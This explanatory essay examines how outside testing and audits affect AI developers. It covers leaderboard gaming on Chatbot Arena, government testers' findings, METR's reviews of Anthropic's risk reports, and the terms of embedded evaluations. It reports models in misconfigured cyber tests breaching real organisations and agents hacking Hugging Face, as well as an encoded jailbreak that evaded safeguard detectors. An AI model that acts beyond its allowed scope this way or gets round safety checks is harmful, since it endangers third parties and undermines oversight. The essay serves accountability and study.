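Chatbot developers often seek outside testing, because a high public ranking is good advertising. Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strong each competitor is from who beat whom. On the usual scale, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

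*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

where *R* is a model's score. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of its contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers entered many unreleased variants of a model under false names and published only the best. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in few contests.

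Choosing the best of many entries inflates a score even if every entry is equally good, because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. Arena, the company that runs the ranking, gives a margin of ±27 points for one score in the dispute. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 14 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score, on average, about 28 points too high.

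Arena estimates a much smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says even that disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also objects that the paper's gain of 100 points or more comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose how widely the scores would vary. These objections are reasonable with regard to luck, since more votes reduce its effect.

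But fresh votes correct only the luck. A variant may also win because it has a quality that voters like and that has little to do with being useful, such as a flattering tone. Suppose that a variant's score is the sum of three independent parts: its usefulness, its superficial appeal and luck. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the total score and *σᵢ* that of one part, picking the best of 27 raises that part by about *2σᵢ²/σ* on average. With invented numbers:

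| Part of the score | Standard deviation among variants | Average gain from picking the best of 27 | Gain left after many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Superficial appeal | 20 | 33 | 33 |
| Luck | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The developer gets a slightly more useful model, but most of the lasting gain is in superficial appeal, because the variants differ most in that respect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Even an honest team will drift towards the voters' tastes, without intending to, if it keeps whichever variant scores highest.

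A developer can also tune a model to those tastes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the ranking's operator as saying that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking. The customised model's good score gave little information about the version people would use.

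Training on the ranking's data has a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of that data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the result cannot be applied to a live ranking with human voters because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model. That limit is fair, but the experiment still shows how much training on one kind of question can raise a model's score on similar questions.

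Developers had unequal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, which by its own figures made up 40.9%. The researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is closer to Arena's figure.

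Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had entered no private variants before they began using such variants to study the ranking.

Private testing is arguably a form of internal quality control, because a developer learns what users think of a model before releasing it. Arena defends it on those grounds, saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive to enter dozens of variants and hide all but the winner's score from the public. Neither side reports whether developers now run more or fewer tests of their own.

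The paper prompted changes to the ranking. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and, when a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By September 2025, LMArena, as the company was then called, was also keeping a public log of changes to its method. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena committed to neither in its reply, and said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

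## What outside testing has changed at frontier AI developers

Voters on Chatbot Arena see only a model's answers. Frontier AI developers invite some outsiders to test models before release, and have begun to show a few of them internal documents and data. These outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's internal checks as well as faults in its products.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company tests its models for hidden abilities and harmful tendencies, and reviews each new model before staff start to use it. It then monitors how the models behave inside the company, restricts what they can access and reviews changes to its code. It also had its own model, Claude, review the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report lists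 several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Most outside assessments of frontier AI developers use only public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Assessors with only this access can rarely tell exactly how a developer ran its own tests or whether it held back a bad result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor takes less on trust. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice reached only the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and so have an interest in more auditing.

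An outside finding changes a developer's internal quality control only if it changes a procedure or a decision. Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets a model to explain how to make a poison. If the developer simply blocks that wording, it repairs the fault but leaves its own checks as they were. It may also add that kind of attack to the tests every new model must pass, which changes a procedure, or delay the model's release, which changes a decision.

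### Faults that government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI described some of their findings in September 2025, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and tested it again after release. It found two security holes that an attacker could combine with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

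The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, adjusted how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. These changes made the products harder to misuse, but most were repairs, and OpenAI could have made all of them without changing how it tests its next model.

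Anthropic described a more far-reaching response in the same month, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. This one encoded the conversation so that Anthropic's detectors did not recognise it. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one. That is a change to the product's defences rather than to internal quality control, which would change if Anthropic also began to search for such attacks itself.

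Both accounts come from the developers, who chose which cases to describe and had reason to present the cooperation as useful. The speed of OpenAI's fix is also weak evidence about its internal checks, because a firm with poor checks can repair a fault in a day once someone has explained it.

According to the broadcaster CNA, outside evaluators conducting a pilot review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 found weaknesses in an internal system that the company uses to monitor its own models. CNA also reported that OpenAI was already expanding the system and says it has fixed the weaknesses, though the evaluators had not verified this.

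### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Government testers mostly attack the models themselves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has also reviewed the safety arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, which estimate how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

The reviews began with a pilot in 2025, when Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would take harmful actions on their own initiative. The assessment was practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the assessment with two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. The internal team had already written a draft of its review, which Anthropic shared with METR. In this case the outside review did not replace the internal one, contrary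 to what the substitution account would predict, but a company publishing a pilot has strong reasons to do both.

In 2026 Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them. METR (2026) reviewed versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. The revision may or may not reflect a change in how Anthropic tested the model.

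METR's next review, in May, dealt with Anthropic's methods more directly. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's models already scored near the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that a model lacked the relevant abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

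METR (2026) judged this evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with 16 people, each answer is worth about 6 percentage points. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do this kind of research and there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field.

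METR expected Anthropic to fix the fault by correcting the public report. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, ask more precise questions and report other measures that would give earlier warning. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger from AI that can greatly speed up research but cannot yet do all of it.

Anthropic's August report fits some of this advice. It includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and changes to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. A developer can use this kind of threshold to detect acceleration long before research is fully automated.

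METR's criticism may have prompted these changes in procedure, but the fact that they came after it doesn't establish that. Anthropic needed better measures anyway, because its tests had stopped being informative and its staff could see their own work speeding up. It may also have planned the new threshold before METR's review.

Outside review of Anthropic was incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap led the company to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews in the first half of 2026 dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they were unlikely to catch the gap.

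METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither. A review based on the company's own account can find gaps in the argument, but it has little chance of finding a test the company ran badly.

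### An early-warning threshold

The second part, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, while Anthropic had said it did not believe they had.

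Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps, by the time it crossed the threshold, to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. If the company wrongly judges that it is below the threshold, it may take those steps too late.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*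 (2026) reports.

Anthropic's public wording, though not false, made the result sound more settled than the company thought it was. Nobody outside the company could have found this by testing its models. The finding suggests that the fault lay more in Anthropic's disclosure than in its internal measurement, which had already produced an estimate close to METR's.

### How fast research was accelerating

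On the same day, METR published a second, more ambitious study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also conducted about 15 interviews.

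Anthropic combines many test results into one index of a model's ability. The main calculation compares how fast this index rose before and after October 2025. METR estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

| Estimate | Factor by which progress or research sped up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, with more than 2 plausible |
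| METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from the index, October | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on what the threshold counts. METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The part due to AI is then

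*1 + 0.8(r − 1)*

which comes to 1.72 when *r* is 1.9. On this count, *r* would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the pace. That is well inside the confidence interval, so the data cannot settle the question either way. If the threshold counts all acceleration, whatever its cause, Anthropic was very close to it or past it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the line.

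METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. The case that AI explains most of it is weaker, because it depends partly on what staff told METR. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of that gap is expected, since a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But the gap also shows why METR had objected in May to a risk assessment based mainly on a staff survey.

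The index covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to mark, and progress on less clearly specified work may have been slower. METR found no bottleneck that was likely to stop progress within a year, but its view on this changed several times as it received more data. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

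### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy, and "new steps" to strengthen safety and security.

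As of 5 November, Anthropic had only promised new security steps. If it takes them because of METR's findings, that will be a change in procedure or even in a decision. But the company might have already planned them, since its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

McCandlish's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic learned much from the report. METR mostly confirmed what the company's leaders already believed, so the public probably learned more than the company did. Publication may still have put pressure on Anthropic to state its position, much as the threat of publication put pressure on chicken plants. A firm that has said publicly that it will act on reaching a threshold has something to lose if a respected outsider reports that it may have done so.

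The assessment may have had a smaller effect on internal checks while it was under way. METR said that two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best spent substantial time collecting and analyzing data for it. An evaluator's request can lead a company to make a measurement. If Anthropic repeats those measurements without METR asking, outside inspection will have added something lasting to its quality control. Some of this work would have happened anyway, because Anthropic was already estimating its own acceleration.

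### Accidents during tests

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers usually build an imitation network and tell the model to attack it. If they set up the network wrongly, the model may reach real systems.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

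The halt is a clear example of a changed decision, but Anthropic made it because of an accident during testing, not because an outsider had found a fault in its checks. It also reduced outside testing for a time, just after the behavior of the company's models had shown why such testing was needed. Anthropic may well have been right to stop until it could run the tests safely. Still, the episode shows that the testing itself can harm another company, a risk that inspections of chicken plants or audit files do not carry.

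An outside partner can add to this risk if each side assumes the other has closed off the network. But developers can make the same mistake without a partner. OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the same summer, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The breaches are therefore stronger evidence that cyber tests are dangerous than that outside partners make them dangerous.

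The lessons a developer draws from such an accident depend on how it explains the cause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic, who says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. Repairing the environment would be enough if it was the whole problem, but if the models should have noticed that they were attacking real organisations and stopped, Anthropic's own tests of their behaviour had also missed something.

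### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors depend partly on what a firm's employees will tell them. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the hack, and Korbak was its main technical contact for the outside evaluators.

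Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. In a longer version of his post, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

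OpenAI disputes this account. It said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside group. Its research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI was still committed to embedding outside assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR declined to comment.

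In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report, which said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter, and their accounts may overlap. An employee who explains an incident to an evaluator has to decide, often mid-conversation, which details the evaluator may hear. If the rules are vague, the company can treat as a leak what the employee considered good cooperation.

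The dismissals could weaken internal checks whatever their cause. The three dismissed employees said in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that former colleagues had become afraid. Employees, like chicken plants that test for *Salmonella*, can be worse off for finding a fault. Anyone who discusses one with an evaluator may fear for their job, and some may then look less hard for faults or write less down. No one has measured whether this happened at OpenAI, and the main witnesses are former employees in a dispute with the company.

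### What would show a causal effect

None of these cases has a comparison group. The studies of workplace inspections had hundreds of firms to compare, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and outsiders test the products of all of them. The deepest assessments are also voluntary. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that does so probably already takes its own checks more seriously than one that refuses. Even if Anthropic's checks later turned out to be better than a rival's, METR's assessment might not be the reason.

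Comparing developers over time is also unreliable, because other events could have led them to test more. Between the start and end of 2026, models became much more capable, agents hacked real companies, over a thousand AI workers called for a slower pace, and states began to require audits. The number of faults that outsiders find is also a poor measure of internal quality control, since each new model brings new faults and testers keep improving their methods.

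To better record what outside testing changes, a developer could seal a dated list of the faults it already knows about, its planned fixes and its planned release date before the testing starts. Outsiders would then test the model without seeing the list. Opening the list afterward would show which faults were new to the developer and which fixes and decisions it changed after hearing about them.

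Such lists would also allow an estimate of *q*, the share of faults that a developer catches itself. Suppose that the sealed list contains 40 faults, and that the outsiders find 20, of which 10 are on the list. Then

*q ≈ 10/20 = 0.5*

and the total number of faults is about 40/0.5 = 80, of which some 30 have escaped everyone. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many of the animals in a second catch they had marked in the first. The method overestimates *q* if some faults are so easy to find that both sides catch them. That matters less for tracking whether *q* rises from one model to the next, provided the testers keep their methods and effort about the same.

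Outside testers would need to find many faults to detect a rise in the share the developer already knew about. If they find 20 faults in each of two models, and the developer already knew of 10 in the first and 14 in the second, the difference could easily be chance. With 100 faults in each model and the same proportions, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

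A rise in *q* would still not show that outside testing caused it. To test that, a developer could choose at random which of its safeguards outsiders examine first, as a computer set the dates of the Norwegian hospital inspections. For example, outsiders could examine six of 12 safeguards in the spring and the other six in the autumn. If staff caught a larger share of the faults in the first six over the summer than in the other six, the outside examination would be the likely reason. The comparison might understate the effect, because the same engineers may work on all 12 and apply what they learned from the first six to the rest.

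## Notice, payment, publication and penalties in AI audits

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In other industries, a firm's response to inspection depended on how likely an inspector was to examine a given piece of work, how much notice the firm had, who chose and paid the inspector, what the public learned and what consequences followed a bad finding. The first agreements with AI evaluators settle only some of these conditions.

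Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. They would also do red-teaming, trying to make a model misbehave to expose its faults.

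OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations. The table combines terms from OpenAI and Apollo Research, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access |
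|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model and records from one large training run |
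| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

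Transluce's task is the most directly relevant to internal quality control, because Transluce will judge OpenAI's own tests. The PCAOB does something similar when it examines an audit firm's internal review programme. Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

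### The chance of being examined

Outsiders already test the models of every leading developer, so a developer can be almost certain that someone will examine its work, but much less certain that they will examine the part that contains a fault.

OpenAI's agreements settle much of the scope of these audits in advance. Infobae reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can decide what to look for in that run and how.

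Suppose a developer does 20 training runs a year and its staff know which one outsiders will examine. Staff have reason to take extra care over that run, and the outsiders have no chance of finding a fault in the other 19. If the outsiders instead picked one run at random after all 20 had finished, each run would have a 5% chance of being examined, and staff could not single one out for extra care. Predictable internal reviews at audit firms had the same problem as the first case.

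Examining the largest run can still be justified. A developer's largest run may well produce its most dangerous model, and researchers estimated that well-targeted inspections did more good than random ones in Gujarat and in American workplaces. But the regulator's own officials chose which plants to inspect in Gujarat, whereas OpenAI has a say in what is inspected at OpenAI. An assessor could get some of the benefits of both targeted and random inspection by examining the largest run and a few others drawn at random.

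Assessors can also get around a firm's preparation by examining old records. Transluce will read many transcripts of past training and test runs, which staff produced before they knew that Transluce would see them. This works only if the assessor gets a fair selection. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had noticed gaps in the data.

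Assessors can also stop tying their work to product launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A developer that expects repeat assessments has a reason to check the models its own staff use as well as the ones it sells.

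### Notice and time

In most industries, an inspection is less effective when the firm knows the date in advance. In AI testing before release, the developer sets the date and the testers get little notice. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, said outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice.

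SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Short visits reduce the chance that outsiders find a fault. Hugging Face's attackers left far more material than three outside reviewers could read in six days on site. The reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often lacked important details or were wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Late visits limit what the developer can do about a fault. A week before launch, the developer can block a dangerous request but has little time to retrain the model or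 redesign its tests.

Embedded evaluators have more time, though staff know they are coming. Transluce announced its pilot on 13 November and planned to start in early December. The Norwegian hospital inspections suggest that an inspection announced in advance can still be useful, at least when inspectors also read earlier records and return to check new ones. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. If it repeats some of the first measurements, it could show whether OpenAI's tests improved.

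Evaluators who stay for several months may also see ordinary practice. If AI researchers get used to observers as quickly as the Tanzanian clinicians did, they will soon work more as they normally do, and any benefit from observation alone will disappear.

### Four levels of assurance

The time and access an auditor has determine how much its conclusions are worth. The scale that Brundage and colleagues propose makes this explicit:

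| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can detect or rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Careless practice, and selective use of good test results |
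| 3, high | Several years | All models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety and security | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, all premises and staff, and unannounced inspections | Significant deception by the company |

At level 1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. It might conclude that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. It also checks whether the model it examined is the one customers use and whether staff followed the company's release procedure. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an audit tests internal quality control thoroughly.

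Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and others soon invested heavily in the methods.

OpenAI's agreements fall between the first two levels. Transluce's pilot is short, but includes internal tests and safety documents. Apollo has four months and can examine training data, but OpenAI selects which employees it may speak to. Brundage and colleagues reserve continuous access to internal messages for level 3, so a promise of full employee-like access went beyond what they thought feasible in January. That may help explain why OpenAI's agreements fell short of such access, though it doesn't explain the restrictions on interviews.

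Unannounced inspections appear only at level 4. Food inspectors and hospital accreditors already use them, and an AI developer could allow some without the new technology that the rest of level 4 requires. For example, an evaluator who already works in the building could ask without notice to see the previous day's monitoring alerts.

### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic both chose Accenture and pays it. In Gujarat, plants that chose and paid their own auditors got false reports. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. It said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

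Accenture has another reason to please Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

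Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which a lenient report could help. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited Enron, because it also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. Accenture won't necessarily overlook faults, and it has its own reputation to protect, but nobody has announced repeat tests that would expose a lenient report.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its pilot, but covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Anthropic has discussed having METR carry out parts of embedded evaluation at METR's own expense.

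An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and make models safer. That could improve internal checks faster than a public report would, but OpenAI could come to rely on Goodfire to find faults. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

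A common fund could separate assessors from the companies they examine. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million at the spending levels they cite. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies after a set period.

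This would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat reform, central payment and independent choice of auditor. Someone would still need to check the assessors' work, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to do this. Rotating assessors would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations have the skills, and harder still if developers barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, as they have considered doing.

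### Control over what the public reads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

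The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One safeguard under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. The fear is reasonable, since someone who has seen how one company trains its models could help another catch up. But judging a model's risk can require the same details, so a company protecting its secrets may also remove the evidence for a criticism.

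Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic can veto the reports of an evaluator it also pays. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

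In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected future evaluations to be more open.

The November agreements are better in this respect. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm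 something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This leaves a large gap, because OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company during an internal test. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could demand changes, but customers and the public would not know what it had learned. Chicken plants responded to the threat that buyers would see their results, but OpenAI faces no such pressure over these models.

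AI evaluators could borrow a compromise from the PCAOB, which keeps clients' names secret and gives firms a year to fix their quality control before it publishes criticism. An evaluator could report that a monitoring system missed a certain type of misconduct without explaining how to evade the system, and release more details if the developer did not fix the fault by a set date.

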